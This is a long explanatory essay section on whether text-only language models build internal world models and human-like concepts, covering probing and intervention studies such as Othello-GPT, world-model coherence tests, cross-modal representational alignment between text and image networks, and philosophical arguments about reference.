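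| Function (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | An internal state that carries information about elms and has the function of doing so | Doubtful outside limited domains | Refers where tuning rewarded accuracy about trees |

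## Do models build internal maps of what text describes?

According to some theories, whether a model's "elm" refers to elms depends on whether the model has an internal state that carries information about elms and uses that information. Researchers can test for this by examining a trained network.

Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a pattern in a network's activations, the vectors its layers compute, represents something, such as the subject of a sentence being plural. Researchers collect activations for many sentences that begin like "The keys to the cabinet" and train a probe, a small classifier, to tell plural subjects from singular ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain that information. The network may still not use it, just as a car's faded paint records years of sunshine without affecting how the car drives.

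To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations so that the probe's output becomes "singular", leave other information as it was, and run the remaining layers. If the network now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", it was using the information. The same method can help explain mistakes. When a network wrongly continues a singular subject with "are", researchers can check whether the probe's output is "plural" and whether correcting the activations also corrects the verb. If so, the network had probably represented the subject as plural.

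### When the probe does the work

A probe can also score well by working out the answer itself. Activations usually preserve most of what was in the sentence, so a powerful enough classifier could work out the answer from the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this problem is for ELMo, an early text-trained network. They first trained probes to name each word's part of speech. Then they trained probes on random labels, giving each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, so "lemon" might be labelled a preposition every time it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe that got them right must have memorised them.

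A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, so its success reveals little about ELMo. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. It is better evidence because it did almost as well on the real labels with much less ability to memorise. The control is imperfect because accuracy on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probed network had random weights. Running the same probe on an untrained network therefore helps too.

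Interventions can mislead as well. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction from a network's activations does not test whether the network needs the information encoded there, because the same information may remain elsewhere, where a newly trained probe could find it.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known use of both tests involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times, and a list of moves doesn't state its current colour.

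In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote games of Othello as sequences of squares, such as F4 or C5, and trained a small language model to predict the next square. Their network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square that players can move to. A program generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random. They did not tell the network that there was a board, that B4 is next to C4, or that discs change colour.

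After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read the state of every square (black, white or empty) from the activations. The best probe with a hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares. On an untrained copy of the network, the same type of probe was always wrong on at least 25%, so the probe was not working out the board by itself. Linear probes had error rates above 20% in every layer.

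Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT stores whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the same white disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. The earlier linear probes had been trained to detect black and white. A linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour from this representation, because that requires combining the disc's status with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares.

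In the intervention, Li and colleagues altered the network's activations until the probe's reading of one chosen square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. For example, suppose black is about to move, with a black disc on D4, a white disc on E4 and nothing on F4. F4 is legal because it traps the disc on E4. If E4 were black, F4 would no longer be legal along that line. They counted every legal move the network missed and every illegal move it included. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 if the edit had left its predictions unchanged.

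They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. No training game contained these positions, so the network could not have memorised what to play in them. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit, adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. Adding the "empty" direction made the network predict moves as if the square had never held a disc, with 0.02 errors on average.

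In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with larger models. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT represents the board internally, but it does not appear to compute that representation in a neat way. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, traced individual neurons, the units within a layer. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, for example when the disc on B4 does not change colour, and later layers then have to correct the error. The rule applies only to those squares, and the network did not reuse it for the same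 pattern elsewhere on the board. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network adds up many such rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a single compact method.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for rules like this automatically. Short decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, accounted well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The researchers then switched off the neurons matched to one pattern that makes a square legal. Outside the centre of the board, this almost wiped out the probability the network gave the square in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. The neurons therefore matter for the rules that the trees describe, but 7.7% is a small share, so the network must have other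 ways to find the move.

It also takes shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it had the complete board. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so a cruder method may be enough. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predicted moves correctly, with 0.11 errors on average. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, not just whether its top choice is legal. The total is low at first and reaches 7.1% by move 58.

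Local rules may suit this kind of network. A person would update the board after each move and use the result for the next one. Othello-GPT has only eight layers to process up to 59 moves, and the layer that finishes computing the board after move 20 does so too late to use the result for move 21. For this reason, one reader of Lin and colleagues' report suggested that a collection of local rules could be close to the best the network can do.

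Whether this counts against an internal model of the game depends on how much of the network's behavior such a model must explain. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as having a model of the board that only partly explains what it does. That fits the evidence, since interventions on the internal board change the network's predictions, but the network also uses shortcuts.

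### Two routes to the same place

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, a probe can read the state of the world from the model's activations. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, use what it represents and work in new situations. Coherence needs a separate test because a model can predict well one step at a time and still have large gaps in coherence.

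*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four game with seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

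Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both. They ran this test on Othello-GPT and on a version that Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games. They also trained new networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. In another test, they sometimes replaced a network's chosen step with another legal one, as when a closed road forces a driver to take a different turn, and counted how often the whole sequence remained legal.

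| Training data | Top prediction legal | Probe finds the state | Same continuations from the same state | Still legal with 10% of steps replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Othello games | 99.99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Championship Othello games | 95% | 91% | 0% | 5% |
| Shortest routes in Manhattan | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Random walks in Manhattan | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

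The network trained on shortest routes almost always gave a legal turn, and a probe could usually identify the intersection a route had reached. But the network rarely treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the directions from the random-walk network, the best of the Manhattan networks. The map contained flyovers and streets running in impossible directions.

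Millière and Buckner cite Vafa and colleagues' study and Lin and colleagues' as evidence that Othello-GPT has no single coherent model of the game. But the Othello network that failed Vafa and colleagues' tests was trained on championship games. The network trained on random games, in which Lin and colleagues found the local rules, passed almost perfectly, so a large collection of local rules can evidently add up to coherent behaviour.

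The difference seems to lie in the training data. Experts avoid bad moves and drivers taking the shortest route never make detours, so their records leave out most possible situations. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily fix this. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on ten times as many near-shortest routes, and it did no better than the one trained on shortest routes. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that a model recovers the structure of its world only as far as the data require. Ordinary writing is probably more like championship games than random ones in this respect, since people write for a purpose.

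Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models that had also gone through post-training. They gave the models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it judged further clues the same way for both sets in only 21% of cases.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how trained networks generalise from a few examples of a new task. The team trained a network to predict the positions of planets, which it did well, and then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. The predicted forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed with the sample of solar systems. For Othello, the team gave each board an arbitrary label, trained networks on a few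 labelled games and looked at how the networks labelled others. The networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves, which their original training had rewarded them for predicting, and not by the full board.

### Places, dates, directions and programs

Ordinary text has no strict rules like Othello's, so it is less clear that training on it would produce an internal map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for one in the base versions of Llama 2, which are text-only models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran place names through each model and saved each layer's activations at the last token of the name. They then used linear regression to predict the place's latitude and longitude from those activations. They did the same with dates, using the names of historical figures and artworks as well as news headlines. The regressions recovered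 both locations and dates, and Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time.

The probe could not have done all the work here. A list of Othello moves determines the board, but the letters in "Lisbon" do not determine where Lisbon is. A probe that had merely memorised coordinates would fail on places left out of its training. An earlier study of geography in language models, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), controlled for memorising by shuffling the correct answers among the items and training the probe again. It scored the probes by

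$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}$$

If a probe missed by 500 km on average with the real coordinates and by 2,000 km with shuffled ones, it would score 0.75.

A probe can also supply part of the map in a subtler way. A model might represent only that Lisbon is Portuguese and coastal, and the probe could learn from its training examples where Portuguese coastal places are. A probe alone also cannot show that a model uses a map. That would require an intervention, such as shifting the activations for "Lisbon" eastwards and checking whether the model's statements about distances and time zones change to match.

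Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested behaviour instead. They used a small grid drawn in text characters to show a model what "left" means, then tested it on related words such as "right" in a similar grid. They ran the same kind of test with colours. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, learned the words it was shown and often correctly applied related words it had not been shown. This supports the idea that if a model already has the relational structure of a set of directions, one or two examples can be enough to fix the meanings of the rest. One limitation is that a grid made of characters is itself text.

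Computer programs are a useful test case because what a program does is exact and easy to check. In *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a network on programs paired with examples of their inputs and outputs. As the network wrote a new program, linear probes could read from its activations an abstract version of the state the program would be in if run to that point, and of later states. The more accurate the probes were, the more often the network's programs were correct.

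They also directly tested whether the probe was doing the interpreting. They changed what the commands in the programming language meant, without changing how programs were written, and trained new probes to read the program states under the new meanings. A probe that worked out the states from the commands should do equally well with either set of meanings. The probes did worse with the new ones, which suggests that the original meanings were in the network. The network was trained only to predict the next token, without the special equipment that Bender and Koller thought a learner would need to interpret such examples.

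### How a word becomes linked to a scene

The probes above show that information is present, but not how a network learns to connect a word with the situation it describes. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied this with transcripts of conversations between children and adults that include notes on what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for its use in notes and one for its use in speech. To the network, the "book" in the note "takes book from mother" and the "book" in the spoken phrase "a book in it" had no more in common than "book" and "horse".

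They trained small networks from scratch on these transcripts by next-token prediction. Then they gave the network a note such as "asked for a new book", followed by the speech "I love this", and measured the probability of the spoken token for "book". For comparison, they replaced "book" in the note with another noun, such as "toy". The effect of the matching note is

$$G = \log \frac{P(\text{spoken "book"} \mid \text{note with "book"})}{P(\text{spoken "book"} \mid \text{note with "toy"})}$$

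averaged over 100 nouns, ten contexts for each, and the 99 possible mismatches. If the matching note raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.2, $G$ would be about 1.4 with natural logarithms. A value of zero would mean that the note made no difference.

In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, $G$ rose steadily during training. Wu and colleagues tested whether $G$ rose only because the two tokens for a word often occurred near each other. Early in training, $G$ was higher for words whose tokens occurred together more often. That relationship then weakened while $G$ kept rising, so simple co-occurrence could not explain the later gains.

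The connection depended on a few attention heads, the parallel components that perform attention in each layer. In a 12-layer network, they were mostly in the seventh and eighth layers. They carried information from the word in the note to the position just before the spoken word, where the network predicts that word. Wu and colleagues call them aggregate heads. Late in training there were about seven per test. Switching them off raised the network's average penalty on the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the probability it typically gives that word. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the penalty at 4.76.

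The experiment failed with a one-directional LSTM, an older type of network that reads from left to right and compresses what it has read into a running memory of fixed size. The LSTM learned which tokens occurred together but gained little from a matching note. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its inability to retrieve a particular earlier token. Having a running memory alone does not explain the failure, because Mamba-2, a newer design, also has one and succeeded.

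Wu and colleagues describe their result as the emergence of symbol grounding, in line with Harnad, because the interventions show a causal link between the word and its ground. But the link runs from one token to another inside the network. Harnad wanted a link from horses to the word "horse", and in this experiment a person made that link by watching the scene and typing "horse" into the notes. Coelho Mollo and Millière would call the network's link relational grounding, which a dictionary also supplies. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one can view the transcript experiments as a study of symbol binding, meaning how a network connects symbols to each other.

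They also ran a version with photographs in place of notes, processed by a network that had never trained on text. The effect was smaller, but the same kind of heads appeared, and switching them off still made the correct word less likely. This is closer to what Harnad had in mind, because the input depends on light from the object rather than on someone's description of it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to adding photographs would still apply, and the experiment no longer concerns a text-only model.

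## Do text-trained and image-trained models arrange concepts alike?

If a model trained only on text and a network trained only on photographs both place lemons near limes and far from lorries, both have probably learned something about the fruit. Neither can have copied the other, because the first has never received a picture of a lemon and the second has never encountered the word. Comparing them therefore tests whether text alone can teach relational structure. The comparison also avoids a weakness of probes, which can learn part of the answer from their own training examples.

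In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that agreement between text-trained and image-trained models is common and growing. They hypothesized that networks with different training objectives and different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner would infer from them what that world is like.

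They offered three reasons to expect text-trained and image-trained models to arrange concepts alike. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training a network on many tasks narrows its options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and there are fewer simple solutions than complicated ones.

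They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one description. Two descriptions then occur close together exactly as often as the matching photographs do. For any two events $a$ and $b$, the pointwise mutual information

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If lemons are in 1% of scenes, fish in 2% and both in 0.1%, the ratio is 0.001/0.0002, or 5, and it is 5 for the pictures as well as for the words. Huh and colleagues showed that one family of learners, which train to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs, ends up with vectors whose similarity matches this quantity. Two such learners, one with pictures and one with text, would then arrange events identically.

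Huh and colleagues' proof holds only when images and text correspond one to one, and it doesn't cover next-token prediction. Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", a counterexample they give in the paper.

### Counting shared neighbours

The usual test starts with photographs that have captions. The image-trained network computes a vector for each photograph and the language model computes one for each caption. For each photograph, the researcher lists the $k$ photographs with the most similar vectors, and for its caption, the $k$ captions with the most similar vectors. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

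$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose $k$ is 10 and the photograph shows a lemon on a plate. If two of the ten photographs nearest to it are paired with two of the ten captions nearest to its own caption, the item scores 0.2. The captions serve only to pair the items, and neither network trains on the pairs.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with image-trained networks using 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. For each photograph and its caption, they checked how many of the same examples the two models represented as most similar to it, called its neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image-trained networks. The highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open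 whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

The test compares whole captions, so a good score shows that the networks represent scenes similarly, but not necessarily individual concepts such as a lemon.

### What would two unrelated networks score?

With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, unrelated lists overlap by about 0.01 on average, so 0.16 is far above chance. For other measures, the score to expect by chance is much less obvious. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities at once and runs from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that CKA gives unrelated data a positive score, which grows with the number of values in each vector relative to the number of items. Larger models have longer vectors, so they can look more alike for that reason alone.

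Choosing which layers to compare causes a similar problem. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually try every pair and report the best score. A language model with 32 layers and an image network with 24 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which photograph and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. If $\tau$ is a score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

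$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's pupil.

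Shuffling cannot show whether the similarity between models comes from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models with one another on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between untrained copies with random weights. The shared-neighbours score was also higher for the untrained copies, at 0.592 against 0.435. The untrained networks had learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their common design and from receiving the same problems. Shuffling would not reveal this, because the untrained networks do represent the same problems as similar. A study that compares language models with each other therefore needs untrained networks as a separate baseline.

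This problem is much smaller when one network receives text and the other receives pictures, because they share no input. In Balestriero and LeCun (2026), *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, an untrained text network scored 0.010 against a trained image network, which is exactly chance.

A score also needs something like a noise ceiling for comparison. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, measured how closely two networks of the same kind agree. The table lists their figures beside the baselines, all for ten neighbours among about 1,000 items.

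| Networks compared | Items | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated networks | Any | 0.01 |
| Untrained text network and image network (Balestriero and LeCun) | Flickr photographs and captions | 0.01 |
| Language model and image network (Herbst and colleagues) | Wikipedia photographs and captions | 0.14 |
| Text-embedding models and image networks (Herbst and colleagues) | Photographs with cleaner, human-written captions | Just above 0.3 |
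| Two language models (Herbst and colleagues) | Wikipedia captions | About 0.5 |
| Two image networks (Herbst and colleagues) | Wikipedia photographs | 0.54 |

The score just above 0.3 is higher than that of CLIP, which was trained on matched pictures and captions. But the higher score comes from text-embedding models, which are language models trained further to produce one good vector for a whole text, so it is weaker evidence about next-token prediction than the score of 0.14 above.

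### Do better language models match images more closely?

If text gradually teaches a model how the world is arranged, the match should keep rising as language models improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026) reported that it had levelled off. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues ran the original test on 55 language models and looked at the newer ones that beat the best model in the 2024 study on at least one of four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' match scores worse than guessing the newer models' average. Restricting the test to base models didn't change this. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well models predicted ordinary text or by a test of common sense.

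Koepke and colleagues' more serious criticism is that the test used only 1,024 photographs. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the image network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both are sensible. When they searched among 15 million items, the score for image and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of networks of the same kind stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop.

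The score held steady when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, whatever the collection's size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is agreement about broad categories.

Captions might leave out the detail needed for a closer match. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. Longer captions improved the match up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, but not beyond. At that point, representational similarity analysis put the match between text and images at 51–58% of the match between image networks. The text–image match was strongest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each network, and fell to 0.55 when they kept them all.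 They concluded that the two kinds of model arrange concepts alike in broad outline but differ in the detail.

Herbst and colleagues replied in November to the claim that the trend had stopped. For 21 language models, they compared accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, with how well each model's neighbours matched those of the image network DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often say little about the picture, and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. The match also had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on a science exam, but no significant correlation with accuracy on school mathematics.

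These results are compatible with most of what Koepke and colleagues found. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they too measured agreement about broad categories. Better language models do seem to agree more with image networks about these categories, at least when the captions describe what is in the picture. The existing evidence suggests that the finer arrangement doesn't converge, but settling this would need a test with good captions in a much larger collection.

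### Moving "elephant" from a text model into an image model

All of these scores are correlations, and two networks could have similar arrangements that neither of them uses. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, ran an intervention. For each word, they calculated which way to push a layer's activations to make the model most likely to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that turns one model's directions into another's. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between points, so it can only work if the two arrangements are already similar.

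They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on other words. In one test, they took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama 3.1, a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the activations of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. The picture showed two dogs side by side, and they changed the activations for only one half. Across several language models and 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half 92% of the time. It never did so when they fitted the rotation on scrambled word pairs. With a single object filling the picture, rotated directions succeeded 87% of the time, against 51% for vectors from GloVe, an older method based on counts of which words occur together.

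However, Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures with text, so it already linked the two. The cleaner test used 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and had never processed a sentence. Adding a rotated word direction from a language model raised the odds of the matching category relative to the others about twentyfold. On a logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related categories, and the intended category ranked above all its relatives in 47% of tests, against 29% by chance. These results again fit a shared coarse map.

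Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about learning from text. People chose the classifiers' categories and labelled the photographs, so human concepts shaped how the classifiers sorted them. Image networks trained without labels showed no such agreement. The rotation also depended on people, since the researchers used several hundred category names to match directions in one model with directions in the other.

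### A theorem about convergence, and a slow way to get there

Balestriero and LeCun proved in October 2026 that convergence must happen under certain conditions for joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to pairs of related inputs, while a second term in its loss keeps the vectors from all collapsing onto one point.

In a world with a finite number of states, each with its own photograph and description, one JEPA could train on pairs of photographs and another on pairs of descriptions, with both sets of pairs connecting the same states. The loss depends only on which states are paired and on the vectors assigned to them, so both networks are solving the same problem with differently labelled inputs. If that problem has only one solution, apart from rotations, the two networks must arrange the states the same way. If the pairs differ somewhat,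 the theorem's extension limits how far apart the two arrangements can be.

The conditions are demanding, but they help explain why language models match images only partly. Balestriero and LeCun showed that the loss for next-token prediction has the same general form, with the beginning of a text and its continuation as the pair. These two halves share a subject, but they also share an author, style and vocabulary, which don't appear in photographs. Two people's descriptions of one scene, by contrast, have little in common except the scene. A model that learns from a text and its continuation will therefore use part of its vectors for author, style and vocabulary.

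To test this, they trained text networks on descriptions of web images. A network trained on pairs of descriptions of the same image needed 21.6 million training samples to reach a match of 0.109 with an image network. A network trained to predict the next token in the same texts needed 900 million samples, 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. With more training, the network trained on pairs reached 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times its size, scored 0.154.

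Their network never received a picture, but pictures still influenced its training. The descriptions were grouped by image, and an image-captioning program had written two of the three descriptions of each image. So the experiment shows that text can carry much more of the arrangement than next-token prediction extracts from it, but not that ordinary writing would work as well. In a smaller experiment, giving a next-token model both descriptions of an image as one text barely helped, raising its score from 0.042 to 0.043.

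### Matching words to pictures with no dictionary

If the arrangements are similar enough, someone could match unlabelled words with unlabelled pictures, as Bender and Koller's third example requires. Schnaus and colleagues tried this in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025), using only the similarities among the words and among the pictures. Their program searched for the pairing of words with pictures that made the two sets of similarities agree best.

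Matching words to pictures by distance alone can give the wrong answer, as the invented distances for lemon, lime and canary show. In the text-only model, the distances are 0.2 for lemon–lime, 0.7 for lemon–canary and 0.8 for lime–canary. In the image-trained network, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The squared differences add up to 0.29 for the correct assignment, but only 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09 if the word "lime" is matched with the picture of the canary and "canary" with the picture of the lime. The best fit therefore matches lemon correctly but swaps lime and canary.

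Adding more words makes each word's pattern of similarities more distinctive, but it also makes the right matching harder to find. Three words allow six assignments, and ten allow 3,628,800, which a computer can still check one by one. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) report in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories with up to 100% accuracy. Schnaus and colleagues also built an image classifier without any labelled pictures that was right 51.1% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Large-scale matching remains an open problem. On 100 categories, Balestriero and LeCun report that language models of up to 8 billion weights put the right label among their first five guesses for at most 56% of pictures. Their own text network reached 64%, where guessing would give 5%.

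A few known pairs make the task much easier. Ramidi and Scharp describe a word-learning simulation that matched two new words with two new pictures. It was correct about 80% of the time when starting with 21 known words and about 90% when starting with 83. In Balestriero and LeCun's idealised setting, the whole rotation can be determined from as many pairs as the vectors have dimensions. Harnad similarly proposed that grounding some words directly can ground the rest.

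### Could the same arrangement fit different things?

Ramidi and Scharp use these results to answer the octopus argument. If the octopus had a camera, it could build an arrangement of its pictures, find the transformation that lined it up with the islanders' words, and work out roughly what a coconut looks like without having seen one. This is a good reply to the claim that text contains nothing that could help. But the octopus needs the camera to do this, and a text-only model has only the arrangement of words, while the researchers in all the experiments above had both arrangements.

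Huh and colleagues make a similar comparison to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. They expect that the person could not do so immediately but, after some visual experience, could easily match the shapes they saw to the ones they knew by touch.

The second arrangement would still not settle what either arrangement is about. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) examines an extreme version of this problem, Putnam's permutation argument. In a world with one lemon and one canary, we could pair the two and swap their names, so that "lemon" refers to the canary and "canary" to the lemon. If we also let "sour" apply to anything whose partner is sour, "The lemon is sour" is still true, because the canary's partner is sour. If we reinterpret every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value, although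 the names refer to different things. So no collection of true sentences, however large, determines by itself what its words refer to.

Image networks rule out many such reinterpretations, because the distances between pictures do not change when we reinterpret the words. If "lemon" fits pictures of lemons much better than pictures of canaries, the swap fails. But we still have to explain, as we did for elms, why the image network's state is about lemons. Landau and Keren (2026) raise this objection to Huh and colleagues in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state usually responds to dogs, but also responds to horses in poor light. We could say that it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and is always right. A similarity score is the same on either reading, and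 two networks that make the same mistakes would match perfectly.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the network does with the state and whether that contributes to success at a task. Murphy and Brostow's experiment partly does this by showing that later layers respond appropriately to the rotated directions. In a text-only model, however, those layers only produce words, so success still means predicting text.

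A shared arrangement doesn't show that a word refers to anything real. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and that pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, although there are no dragons. They think the shared structure comes from people, who experience things in certain patterns and then produce texts and images with the same patterns. They argue that a word refers to lemons because lemons played the right part in that process. They reject the idea that the shared structure reveals what reality is fundamentally like.

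On this view, causal history fixes what a word refers to. Many philosophers reply to Putnam in the same way, saying that the right interpretation is the one that respects the causal links between words and things. Putnam answered that a theory about causal links is just more sentences, open to reinterpretation like the rest. The usual response is that the links themselves fix reference, whether or not anyone has a theory of them. If so, the match with image networks is evidence about how much a text-only model has learned about lemons, but not about whether its word "lemon" refers to them.

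The permutation argument is harder to answer for number words, because a number like seven doesn't cause anything. But it is equally hard to answer when people use those words.

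## Do human-like concepts form in a model trained only to predict text?

Most people would like to know whether a language model organises lemons, dogs and lorries as a person does, rather than as an image-trained network does. Testing this requires human data and, to rule out the influence of human raters, a base model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They used 67 models, all base models, and did most of their analysis on LLaMA3-70B, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. They concluded that human-like concepts can emerge "purely from language prediction without real-world grounding".

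### From a description to a word

Their task reverses a dictionary: the model receives a description and has to supply the word. For most analyses, the descriptions came from THINGS, a database of definitions and photographs for 1,854 everyday objects. Xu and colleagues put an arrow between each description and its word, and they began every prompt with some completed pairs, called demonstrations. An invented prompt with two demonstrations looks like this:

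```
a small bed with high sides for a baby => crib
a hand tool for driving in nails => hammer
a sour yellow citrus fruit =>
```

A base model only continues text, and the obvious continuation here is "lemon".

Starting from a description avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat" and lets different wordings lead to one concept. For example, "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and "Earth's natural satellite" should both produce "moon". Xu and colleagues took the vector from the second-last layer at the last arrow as the model's representation of the concept. At that point, the model has processed the whole description but has not yet produced a word. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024), by some of the same researchers, had already adapted this classic task to test language models. Models that did well on it also did well on commonsense reasoning, but not necessarily on grammar.

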